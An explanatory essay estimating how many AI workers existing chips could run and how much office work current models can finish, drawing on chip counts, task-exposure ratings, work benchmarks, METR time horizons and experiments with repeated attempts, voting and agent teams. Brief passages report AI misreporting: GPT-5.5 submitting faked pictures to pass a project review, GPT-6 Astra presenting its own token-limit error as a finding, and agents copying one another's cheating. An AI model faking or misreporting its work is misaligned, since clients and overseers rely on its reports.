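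Two of these steps need correcting, and the corrections largely offset each other. Amazon's price of about $12 an hour was very high. Epoch AI reports that companies renting H100s for a year paid a little over $2 an hour by 2024. At $2, the same $6 buys three hours on an H100 instead of half an hour, so the number of workers falls to a sixth. But chips can run all 168 hours of the week, compared with about 40 for an office worker, which raises the number about fourfold. Together the corrections lower Milkweed's figure from 8 million workers to about 5.6 million.

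The stock of chips has also grown. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated it at about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide, five times the figure Milkweed used. With both corrections, those chips could run 28 million AI workers, or about 3% of the world's office workforce, if they did nothing else, but most were already in use for other work. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta's AI lab and SpaceXAI together used about 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Much of the rest was used by other cloud customers or for selecting the posts and advertisements people see.

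Starting from money instead of chips gives a smaller number. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) estimated that there were only 6.8 million AI workers worldwide in early 2026. It assumes each one produces 100 tokens a second for 40 hours a week, which is 2.9 million tokens in an eight-hour day and well within the range from METR's tasks. One of its three methods estimates how many such workers the industry's revenue of about $90 billion a year could pay for. That revenue comes to about $13,000 a year for each of the 6.8 million workers. The estimate is closer to the amount of AI labour that customers were buying than to the amount the chips could supply.

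The largest count comes from *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026). Li and Bye projected how many AI chips manufacturers can make from 2025 through 2027, given the supply of the fast memory those chips need, and multiplied that by the number of agent sessions each chip can run at once. With the most capable models, the chips could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents. Working nonstop, those agents would put in as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, the chips could run 1.9 billion agents, which would match the hours of 8 billion employees.

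These are hours of running time, and an hour of an agent's time may produce more or less than an hour of a person's, because agents work much faster but the quality of their work varies. The count also includes chips that companies will use for training, and some that may sit in warehouses waiting for a data centre. Li and Bye doubt that there will be enough demand. If a fifth of the computing power served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year, but the leading developers' revenue would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 even if it kept growing fivefold a year.

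### How fast the number could grow

In the May 2026 supply model, the world's capacity to produce tokens grows 3.4-fold a year for a model of fixed size. More recent growth has been faster. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that capacity for agent work had grown 4.6-fold, while raw computing power had grown 2.6-fold. The first figure is higher because it also counts memory and the links between chips, which agents depend on heavily. Production was still accelerating in late 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter, more than OpenAI's total stock at the end of 2025.

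Demand appears to be growing faster still. According to Epoch AI, the number of tokens Google processes has been rising about tenfold a year, as has the estimated total across all providers. Neither figure accounts for model size, so part of the rise may come from small, cheap models. But if demand for large models grew tenfold a year while supply grew 3.4-fold, the ratio of demand to supply would triple every year. Prices would rise, and companies would reserve the best models for their most valuable work. Anthropic has already lowered its users' quotas at busy hours. If scaling halted, demand might grow more slowly, since much of it has come from new uses for better models.

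Meta and Apple are running large numbers of AI workers alongside their own staff. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, which Epoch AI converts to about a million output tokens per employee per day. By METR's measure, that is between an eighth of an AI worker and slightly more than one per employee. Some of Apple's engineers can reportedly spend up to $300 a day, enough for about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7. Some of these companies' tokens surely go to failed attempts and work that nobody uses, so heavy use does not mean that AI is doing a whole person's job.

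Falling prices have been a bigger source of growth than new chips. Milkweed expected the share of office workers that AI could match to rise from 1% in 2025 to 10% in 2026 and 100% in 2027, assuming that the cost of inference fell at least tenfold a year. Prices have fallen that quickly, by 13-fold a year according to a September 2026 article from Epoch AI. But much of that decline comes from newer, smaller models, so it would slow if all training stopped.

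The estimate of 10 to 100 million workers for the end of 2026 excludes any savings from cheaper models. It starts from the 5 to 54 million workers that the Blackwell chips could support on long tasks at the end of 2025. Adding the other 60% of computing power raises this to about 13 to 135 million, on the generous assumption that older chips run agents equally well. If computing power grows fourfold during 2026, between the trend of 3.4 times a year and the recent 4.6, the total reaches about 54 to 540 million. Li and Bye use a fifth as the share of capacity for paying customers. If the same share goes to AI workers, there would be about 11 to 108 million of them, or 1% to 10% of the world's office workforce.

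The number of AI workers would reach one billion in two to four years if chip capacity for such work kept growing 3.4-fold a year. It would take six to eleven years if hardware grew only 1.5-fold a year, as OpenAI's might if each expansion takes longer to build than the last.

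## Estimating how much work current models can do

The 10 to 100 million AI workers that existing chips could run would be useful only for work that today's models can do. Estimates of how much they can do range from about 12% of US wages to more than half of all US work tasks. Researchers make these estimates by rating written descriptions of tasks, looking at what people already use AI for, or giving models work and judging the results.

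### Rating tasks from their descriptions

Most estimates of exposure, the share of tasks a model could do or speed up, go back to *GPTs are GPTs* (2023) by Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock. They used O*NET, a US government database that breaks about a thousand occupations into some 19,000 tasks. Human raters and GPT-4 sorted the tasks into three groups. A task is directly exposed if a language model on its own could at least halve the time a person needs, with no loss of quality. It belongs to a second group if the model could do this only with extra software, such as a tool that searches a company's documents. All other tasks are unexposed.

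About 15% of US tasks were directly exposed, and adding the second group raised the share to between 47% and 56%. The extra software made an even bigger difference to the number of jobs with more than half of their tasks exposed. In the version published in Science, 1.8% of jobs met that threshold with a simple chat interface. Tawil gives the figure with added software as more than 46% of workers.

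The higher figures were partly a forecast in 2023, because much of the software they depended on did not exist. Agents that search files, run programs and fill in spreadsheets are now ordinary products, so the higher figures describe the present better than the lower ones. They are still guesses based on written descriptions of the tasks, made without trying them.

A task can also be exposed to AI without being fully automatable. If half of all working hours go to exposed tasks and AI halves the time each one takes, people save a quarter of their hours but still spend another quarter on those tasks. Economists such as Daron Acemoglu have used exposure figures to forecast output, and their forecasts depend heavily on how much time they assume AI saves on each task.

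The Iceberg Index, which Chopra and colleagues published in 2025, weights the ratings by pay. They matched the skills that 151 million US workers use against what more than 13,000 existing AI tools can do. The overlap came to 11.7% of all wages, or about $1.2 trillion a year. Technology jobs, where AI's effects were already visible, accounted for only 2.2% of wages, and most of the remaining overlap was routine work in administration, finance and professional services. The total is far below 47% because the index covers only existing tools, while Eloundou and colleagues also counted software that someone could build. The index measures overlap in skills, so it can't show how often the tools would get a whole task right.

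### What people use AI for

Anthropic's Economic Index sorts conversations with Claude by the O*NET task they most resemble. Its first report, in February 2025, found that people in about 36% of occupations used Claude for at least a quarter of the occupation's tasks. A task counts once enough conversations involve it, even if few people in that occupation use AI for it, or they use it for a small part of the task.

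*Labor market impacts of AI*, published in March 2026 by Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic, introduced a stricter measure called observed exposure. The measure counts a task only if a model could in theory speed it up and people were using Claude for it at work. It gives more weight to uses where Claude does the task itself than to those where it helps a person do it. In computer and mathematical occupations, language models could in theory speed up 94% of tasks, but Claude's observed use covered 33%. About 30% of US workers had jobs with no coverage.

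Mollick would see unused potential in this gap, but some workers may have tried AI, found the results poor and gone back to doing the task by hand. The usage data don't distinguish between these explanations. They also cover only Claude, leaving out ChatGPT, Gemini and other models, so they understate AI use.

A high success rate among users would not show how much work current models can do, because people choose what to delegate. Someone who has learned that Claude writes good test code and bad project plans will ask it for test code.

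### Tests on professional work

Tests avoid this problem by fixing the tasks in advance. OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations that account for a large part of US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. The tasks took people seven hours on average. Other professionals compared the AI's result with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. Tawil reports that on a subset of 220 tasks, judges rated the work of GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, at least as good as the expert's 83% of the time.

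Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) argues that this result doesn't carry over to offices. If it did, models would already be doing most professional work. The paper's reason is that a test researchers can run quickly and regularly needs clean tasks with a clear end. In GDPval, someone has already decided what needs doing, gathered the files and written the instructions, which can be much of the work in an ordinary job.

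Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, object to GDPval for another reason. They think a test should concentrate on fields where the best models are most valuable, such as chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading. Their own test leaves out government and real estate. That focus makes sense for tracking the best models, but GDPval's choice of occupations is better for estimating the share of the whole economy's work that models can do.

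The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on whole freelance projects. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed through the hiring site Upwork, in 23 fields including architecture, video animation, audio production and data analysis. The projects were worth over $144,000 in total. Half took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and the average was 28.9 hours. Human reviewers compare the agent's files with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work.

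The best agent's work passed on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. By July 2026 the record was 16.1%, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the Center's update.

| Model | Projects a client would accept | Spending limit per project | Cost per accepted project at the limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% | $150 | $930 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 | $600 |
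| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $50 | $790 |

The last column divides the spending limit by the success rate to give the maximum computing cost per successful project. The actual cost was surely lower, since some attempts would have spent less than the limit. The average project was worth about $600, so even Fable 5 may not have been cheaper than the freelancers, even without counting the time needed to sort good results from bad. US export controls interrupted the test of Fable 5 after 218 projects. If it had failed all of the remaining 22, its score would still have been 14.6%.

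Part of the improvement came from a better scaffold. A second agent acted as a demanding client, opening the files, checking them against the brief and sending them back until it approved them or the budget ran out. But models did badly as final judges. Automated reviewers overstated GPT-5.5's success rate nearly threefold. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked pictures of a 3D model, which a reviewer could discover only by opening the 3D model itself.

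The gap between 83% on GDPval and 16% on the Remote Labor Index comes mostly from differences in the tasks, and little of it from the few months between the models. A GDPval task requires one well-specified document or file, while a Remote Labor Index project requires everything a client would pay for. The index also contains far more design, video and audio work than a typical office does. It therefore probably understates how much general office work the models can do, and GDPval probably overstates it.

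### How long a task the models can complete

METR has the longest series of comparable results. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled professionals set the times for the tasks, which are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and agents attempt each one six times. METR fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the length of the task, which one can write as

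p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs to do the task, k measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, because p is one half when t equals h.

The length of task an agent can handle depends heavily on the required reliability. Suppose h is 40 hours and k is 0.8, a value chosen only for illustration. The agent then succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 7 hours, 90% on tasks of 2.6 hours, and 99% only on tasks of about 8 minutes.

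*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% horizon. The best models then had a horizon of around 50 minutes, which had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. By early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the uncertainty interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the test had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. The test included 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. Cotra reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably.

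METR added much longer tasks to its tests in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing figures from The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this task length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The work-week figure is probably somewhat too high, because many task lengths are rough estimates. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that correcting for this might lower the best models' 50% horizons, the task lengths at which they succeed half the time, by about 30%, with a range of 0% to 60%.

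The same errors lower the 80% horizon. That may help explain why commenters on *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, noticed that the 50% horizon had begun to rise faster than the 80% horizon, after the two had risen together.

A model with a one-week horizon can't necessarily do a week of someone's job. METR's tasks come with full instructions and a clear test of success, and the people whose times set the task lengths were new to the tasks. METR compares these people to new hires or outside contractors, who would be slower than an employee who knows the project. A model's success rate also varies among tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5, whose 50% horizon is about two and a quarter hours, always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

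Time horizons also differ between kinds of work. Epoch AI cites a finding that they are 40 to 100 times shorter when an agent has to operate a computer by looking at the screen. If that ratio still held, a 40-hour horizon in software would correspond to a horizon of 24 minutes to an hour for this kind of work. 新智元 reports that task length did not predict difficulty on the Remote Labor Index.

METR also tested models on tasks that depend on judgement in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In one task, models had to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models rated philosophical arguments less well than people did.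 Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, which would explain why models' judgement has lagged behind their programming.

AI agents' time horizons are much shorter on real work inside AI companies than on METR's tests. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI looked at research tasks that its staff gave agents in October and that would take a person two to four hours. It estimated that the agents completed 46% of them without help. That implies a 50% horizon of very roughly three hours, compared with about 40 hours on METR's tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds an even bigger gap at 80% success, where horizons on METR's scale are 33 times those inside OpenAI and 41 times those inside Google. Naam extrapolated the METR figures from the models' general benchmark scores, so the exact ratios are shaky,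 but a gap of more than tenfold is harder to dismiss.

### Epoch AI's attempts to automate its own work

In February 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI chose three tasks that had already come up at work and spent 30 to 60 minutes on each, trying to get an AI agent to do it. Ho judged each result by whether he would use it.

| Task | Result in February 2026 | Ho's chance of success by the end of 2026 | Date by which Ho gave even odds |
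| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rebuild the website for an economic model | Working site with wrong numbers and missing features | 10% | Late 2027 |
| Write a newsletter article from supplied data | Readable, but quicker to rewrite than to fix | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Move a finished article from Google Docs to two websites | Main text copied to one site, with invented footnotes | 10% | Mid-2028 |

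The article failed even after Ho gave Claude about forty comments over two rounds. The third task, two hours of dull clerical work for a person, went worst, though someone rating task descriptions would surely have called it the easiest of the three. Claude could not copy and paste the whole document. ChatGPT's browser agent copied the text, but at one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the garbled version to more than ten thousand subscribers.

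Ho acknowledges that heavier users of AI might have got more out of the same models. The models have also improved since, so Epoch AI repeated the exercise on a larger set of tasks. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models regular tasks such as graphic design and planning research projects, and marked the results against what they would expect of an employee. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average.

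That doesn't mean they could do 65% of the work. Hong and colleagues would have rejected every result or sent it back for revision, and the unmet requirements were often the difficult ones. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a major finding about the models, which a manager who skimmed the report might well have believed.

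The models did reach the standard on one task, making a basic chart. Fable 5.1 usually made an acceptable one at the first attempt, so Epoch AI removed the task from the test and now partly automates it. As a result, the score on the remaining tasks slightly understates what the models can do. Hong (2026) tested newer models in November for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and again none met the standard.

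Ho chose tasks partly because they were hard for AI, but the trials show that the results depend heavily on how strict the standard is. An output can score two thirds on a checklist and still leave a person with most of the work.

### A programmer's job by all three methods

The claim that existing models are enough is strongest for programming. AI companies have concentrated on it for good reason. By Epoch AI's figures, the US has about 1.7 million software engineering jobs with median pay of $133,000, and 350,000 writing jobs at around $70,000, so total wages are about nine times as large for software. A computer can also check much of a programmer's work.

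| Method | What it counts | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exposure ratings | Tasks in computer and mathematical jobs that AI could speed up | 94% |
| Observed use | Computer programmers' tasks covered by use of Claude | 75% |
| Test with clean tasks | Software tasks of about a week that the best models complete | 50% |
| Results at work | OpenAI's research tasks of two to four hours that agents complete unaided | 46% |

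The 75%, from Massenkoff and McCrory, is the highest coverage of any occupation they studied. The first two rows count tasks in which AI plays any part, however small. The last two count finished work, but OpenAI's staff chose which tasks to hand over, so the 46% would probably be lower across all their work. Success also varied widely by type of task, with agents succeeding at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

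Tawil notes that leading engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic say they have almost entirely automated their coding. This is compatible with the 46%, because an engineer who no longer types code still has to find out what users want, decide what to build, notice when an agent has solved the wrong problem, and fit its work into a system that other people are changing. O*NET lists tasks separately and mostly leaves out this work of joining them together. METR's tests also leave it out, because the agent gets complete instructions before it starts.

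In many other jobs, the work between tasks takes up even more of the day. Mollick, who had early access to Claude Fable 5.2, calls it almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done with a computer. But he adds in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) that using a computer is just one task among many in most jobs.

### A range for today's models

Estimating how much of the economy's work models can do requires knowing what share they could usefully attempt and how often they finish it to an acceptable standard. The exposure ratings that include added software put the first number at about half of US work. That figure treats all tasks as equally long. The ratings also date from 2023, but newer software has mostly made them more realistic.

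For the second, the Remote Labor Index gives 16% and OpenAI's internal results give 46%. The index understates what the models can do, since it contains so much design and video work and the latest score is from July. OpenAI's figure overstates it, since the company's staff know the models unusually well and choose what to delegate. Multiplying each by one half gives 8% and 23%. A fair range for the models of late 2026 is therefore about 10% to 25% of US working hours, counting only work that AI could finish unaided to an acceptable standard. The range accounts for failed attempts, but not for the time people spend finding them.

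The Iceberg Index's 11.7% of wages falls near the bottom of this range. The top of the range matches the savings if AI halved the time people spend on every exposed task. This agreement is reassuring but partly coincidental, because the three figures measure different things.

If employers could prepare all exposed work as neatly as GDPval prepares its tasks, GDPval's 83% would raise the estimate to about 40%. That preparation also takes human time, so 40% is a ceiling for today's models. All these shares would be lower worldwide, because a larger share of people work in farming, construction and other physical jobs that language models can't do.

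## Whether more copies can make up for missing ability

The estimate that today's models could do the work that fills 10% to 25% of US working hours assumes roughly one attempt at each task. With enough chips, an employer could run several copies on the same task and keep the best result, have the copies vote on the answer, or divide a large job among them. All three methods can improve the work, but only under conditions that many ordinary jobs don't meet.

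### What repeated attempts buy

If one attempt succeeds with probability p, then n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

A model that succeeds at a task 20% of the time has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts, and a 99% chance in twenty. A model that succeeds 1% of the time needs 69 attempts for even odds. If a model has no chance of succeeding, running more copies doesn't help. These calculations also count a task as solved if at least one attempt is correct, but somebody still has to find the correct one.

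*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested this on models that are now very old. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software problems, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 15.9% with one attempt per problem. With 250 attempts per problem it solved 56%, compared with the 43% that the best system of the time solved with one. Correct attempts were easy to identify because each software project came with tests that a computer could run on every attempt.

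The improvement from 15.9% to 56% is large, but much smaller than the formula predicts. If the model had a 15.9% chance of solving each problem on every attempt, 25 attempts would solve almost 99% of them. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, fell even further short. It solved 0.02% of a set of programming-competition problems with one attempt. The formula predicts 86% with 10,000 attempts, but the model solved 7.1%. The predictions are too high because they apply the average success rate to every problem, when the model has almost no chance of solving many of them.

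Brown and colleagues found that a different curve usually fits better:

share solved ≈ exp(a × n^b), with a and b both negative

When this curve is drawn through DeepSeek's results for one attempt and for 250, it gives 27% for five attempts, close to the measured 30%. Extended further, it gives 70% for 2,500 attempts and 80% for 25,000. At DeepSeek's price of 0.72 cents an attempt, 250 attempts cost $1.80 per problem and 25,000 cost $180. The 70% and 80% figures are extrapolations, since nobody ran that many attempts, but they suggest how quickly the returns diminish.

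Eight Pythia models solved none of the competition programming problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each. Brown and colleagues suspect that the models' training data contained too little code. But on mathematics problems, 10,000 attempts raised the share solved by one of the smallest Pythia models from 0.27% to 57%, though short numerical answers leave more room for lucky guesses.

The mathematics tests also show that extra attempts add little when there is no reliable way to pick out the right answer. Meta's Llama-3-8B produced at least one correct answer to 82.9% of the problems with 100 attempts at each, and to 98.4% with 10,000. But when the final answer was chosen by taking the most common one or by having another model score them, the extra attempts raised the share of problems answered correctly only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

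### Failures that repeat

Newer models show the same pattern on longer tasks. GPT-5 always solved a third of METR's roughly two-hour tasks and never solved another third. If it had a 50% chance on each attempt at the rest, its overall success rate would be 50% with one attempt and 66% with six. If every task instead had a 50% chance of being solved on each independent attempt, the success rate with six attempts would be 98%.

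*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites a count across METR's data in which an agent's runs on a task either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. If the runs had been independent, with success depending only on the model and the length of the task, the figure would have been about 60%. Copies of one model share the same weights, so they tend to make the same mistakes, and a second opinion from another copy is worth much less than one from another person.

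Running more copies can still help on hard tasks. By Cotra's count, Claude Opus 4.6 solved ten of METR's 19 longest software tasks in some runs but not reliably. An employer with a good automatic test could get finished work on those ten by running more copies. More copies would also have failed on the five tasks it never solved, at least within the handful of attempts METR made.

Repeated attempts also reduce the effective number of AI workers. If every task takes six attempts, the chips that could support 10 to 100 million workers at the end of 2026 could do the work of only about 2 to 17 million.

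### Voting on every step

Voting works much better when people can split a job into tiny steps that each have one right answer. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, demonstrated this with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. A model that makes one mistake in a thousand moves has practically no chance of making them all correctly.

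They gave every move to a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that does not reason at length. Each copy received the current position, the previous move and the strategy, and returned one move and the resulting position. The software kept asking new copies until one answer was d votes ahead of every other. If each copy is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes go to a single rival answer, then

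chance that the right answer wins = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^d)

When p is 99.9%, requiring a lead of three votes cuts the chance of a wrong decision from one in a thousand to about one in a billion. The table applies the same formula to a puzzle of this length, with a target of a 95% chance of finishing without an error.

| Success rate on one step | Lead needed | Average votes per step |
| --- | --- | --- |
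| 99.9% | 3 | 3 |
| 99% | 4 | 4 |
| 90% | 8 | 10 |
| 60% | 42 | 210 |
| 50% or less | No lead is enough | Not applicable |

Voting takes little compute when a model is nearly always right, and much more when it is only slightly better than a coin toss. If the model is right less than half the time and its wrong answers all agree, requiring a larger lead makes the wrong answer more likely to win. In practice, voting can still work below 50%, because wrong answers often differ from one another and the right one only has to be the most common.

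The system solved the puzzle perfectly. Meyerson and colleagues concluded that dividing work into very small pieces may be an alternative to building ever better models. The result is the best experimental support for the claim that existing models are enough, because the model used was small and cheap even by 2025 standards.

But the experiment left out most of what makes work hard. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the copies only had to carry it out. The researchers also knew in advance what counted as a step and could compare answers exactly. A lawyer drafting a contract has no list of a million small moves to follow, and two good drafts of a clause rarely match word for word. Meyerson and colleagues say that finding the right way to divide a task is a separate, open problem.

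Shared errors could have spoiled even this result, because voting would have confirmed any mistake that all the copies made. In a trial on 10,000 sampled moves, the model never got the same move wrong in two separate runs, so its mistakes were close to independent. In the full run, however, one move took 18 rounds to settle. The software discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because confused answers tended to be wrong in the same way.

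### Reliability on long tasks

Most work falls between a puzzle with a million known steps and a single question. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple model for such tasks. Suppose an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of the task, measured by the time a person would need. If h is the length at which it succeeds half the time, its chance on a task of length t is

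success rate = 0.5^(t/h)

Doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. For an agent that completes 16-hour tasks half the time, the model gives 80% reliability on tasks of 5.2 hours, 90% on tasks of 2.4 hours, and 99% on tasks of 14 minutes.

If agents fail this way, checking their work partway through a task is extremely valuable. An agent would finish a 160-hour task, ten times as long as its horizon, about once in 1,000 runs. If someone could cut that task into 160 one-hour pieces and test each piece before the next began, each attempt at a piece would succeed almost 96% of the time, and repeating the failed ones would add less than 5% to the cost. With such checks, more copies could handle tasks of almost any length.

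Few long tasks divide so neatly. METR doesn't count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could work on them at the same time. It has in mind tasks like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that only makes sense to someone who remembers the earlier ones. An agent's work on one piece can also pass a test but include a choice that ruins a later piece.

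The constant-rate model is also too optimistic about reliability. The forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% reliability and 25 minutes at 80%. METR's original figures for Claude Opus 4.6, which it corrected in March 2026, were 14.5 hours and just over one hour.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon if the failure rate is constant | 80% horizon if it declines | METR's 80% horizon |
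| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 9 minutes | 15 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 44 minutes | 21 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 hours 30 minutes | 4 hours 40 minutes | 2 hours 10 minutes | 1 hour 3 minutes |

The fourth column uses the model that Ord moved to in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton in which an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task:

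success rate = 0.5^((t/h)^w)

A value of 1 for w gives the constant rate. Hamilton's estimates for AI agents cluster around 0.6, which means agents do better than the constant rate predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon and worse on shorter ones. With a 16-hour horizon, the 80% figure falls to 2.4 hours and the 99% figure to 50 seconds. METR's own curve fits the data slightly better and, by Ord's account, gives 99% horizons about 20 times as long. Ord concludes that nobody really knows the models' 99% horizons. METR doesn't publish them because measuring them would take many more tasks, all very short.

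Zhao disputes the explanation. If an agent's failure rate is constant within each task but much higher on some tasks than on others, the longest tasks it completes will mostly be ones with a low failure rate, so its failure rate will appear to fall with length. Success rates at different lengths can't distinguish between these explanations, but repeated runs can help. If the rate were constant and all tasks of the same length were equally hard, tasks would have to be four times shorter for an agent to be as likely to succeed four times in a row as it was to succeed once. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data that found they had to be only about 2.4 times shorter. Under Zhao's assumptions, which the data can't verify, none of the models shows a failure rate that clearly declines within a task.

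The repeated runs suggest that failures come mostly from particular tasks being hard for the model. If so, new attempts at those tasks will often fail too. More copies would help more if failures were mostly random slips, because new attempts would often avoid them.

The length of a task is also only a rough guide to how hard AI finds it. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks. Difficulty barely rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but it rose steadily beyond that. A small change in a model's ability can therefore move its 80% horizon from a few minutes to half an hour, which is another reason to treat the middle rows of such tables as approximate.

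Reliability is lower still on real work inside AI companies. Naam's figures imply that AI succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks that would take a person up to about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. An employer who needs that success rate could delegate only short research tasks without checking the results.

### When a team beats a single agent

Copies can divide a task instead of all repeating it. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of teams in 260 set-ups, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In some teams the agents worked separately and combined their results at the end. In others they talked to one another, reported to a coordinator, or did both. Every set-up had the same tools, instructions and total computation.

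| Type of task | Change compared with one agent | Team |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Financial analysis | +80.8% | Agents with a coordinator |
| Web research | +9.2% | Agents that talk to one another |
| Planning in a game | −39% to −70% | All four kinds |

These are relative changes, so a gain of 80.8% would lift a success rate of 35% to 63%. Financial analysis is easy to divide because one agent can study revenue while another studies costs. In the planning game, every action changes what is possible next, so agents that each see only part of the situation interfere with one another. A single agent also has a full record of what it has done, while agents in a team have to condense their information into messages.

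Teams also did worse once a single agent succeeded at more than about 45% of tasks, because there was less left to gain and the overhead of coordination remained. Agents working separately amplified errors 17.2-fold by Kim and colleagues' measure, compared with 4.4-fold when a coordinator checked their work. Agents in a team can also copy one another's cheating.

The study is weaker evidence against using more copies than it seems. Kim and colleagues held total computation fixed, so each member of a team had less to work with than an agent working alone. A company with spare chips could give every member as much computation as the lone agent had. The study's statistical model also explains only about 37% of the variation in results, so the 45% threshold is a rough guide. The newest models may coordinate better, too.

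Coordination does take more effort in larger teams. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) takes its title from a classic book on why adding programmers to a late project makes it later. In its experiments on building web applications, token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose in larger teams, while total use kept rising with team size. This suggests that small teams are the economical choice for this kind of work, but it doesn't show that eight agents produce the best software, because tokens per agent measure cost rather than quality.

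Much larger teams do better on some problems. In *Noam Brown*, Patel (2026) interviewed the OpenAI researcher about the system that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The system ran 10,000 agents for 88 hours and used 130 billion tokens. Brown explained that models generally do better the longer they reason, but that at some point nobody wants to wait for the answer. Teams shorten the wait by reasoning in parallel. They are less efficient than a single agent because no member has the whole context, and Brown acknowledged that there is little good science on teams of this size.

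A single agent working at the same average speed would have needed a century to do the same work. At 0.8 to 8 million tokens per human workday, the range from METR's software tasks, the run contained roughly 65 to 650 years of human work. It would have cost about $4 million at GPT-5.5's price of $30 per million output tokens, though OpenAI used an unreleased model with no public price.

### Mathematics as the best case for numbers

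The most impressive examples of what many copies can do come from mathematics, and the Navier–Stokes result is only one of them. In October 2026 OpenAI posted manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each.

The model therefore made progress on about 9% of the problems. That is an excellent result in mathematics, where every solution is valuable and failures waste little more than computing time, but it wouldn't be enough in an office. If an AI could finish only the 9% of a company's invoices that it happened to be good at, the company would still need people for the other 91% and would have to find out which were which. The batch shows what a very able model can do when many copies work on separate problems, but it is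 weak evidence about repeated attempts, since most problems got one prompt.

In the other examples, dozens of agents translated large proofs into Lean, a computer language that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) describes how agents working under one researcher translated a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's agents took 24 days to translate the classification of finite simple groups, a human proof of about 15,000 pages.

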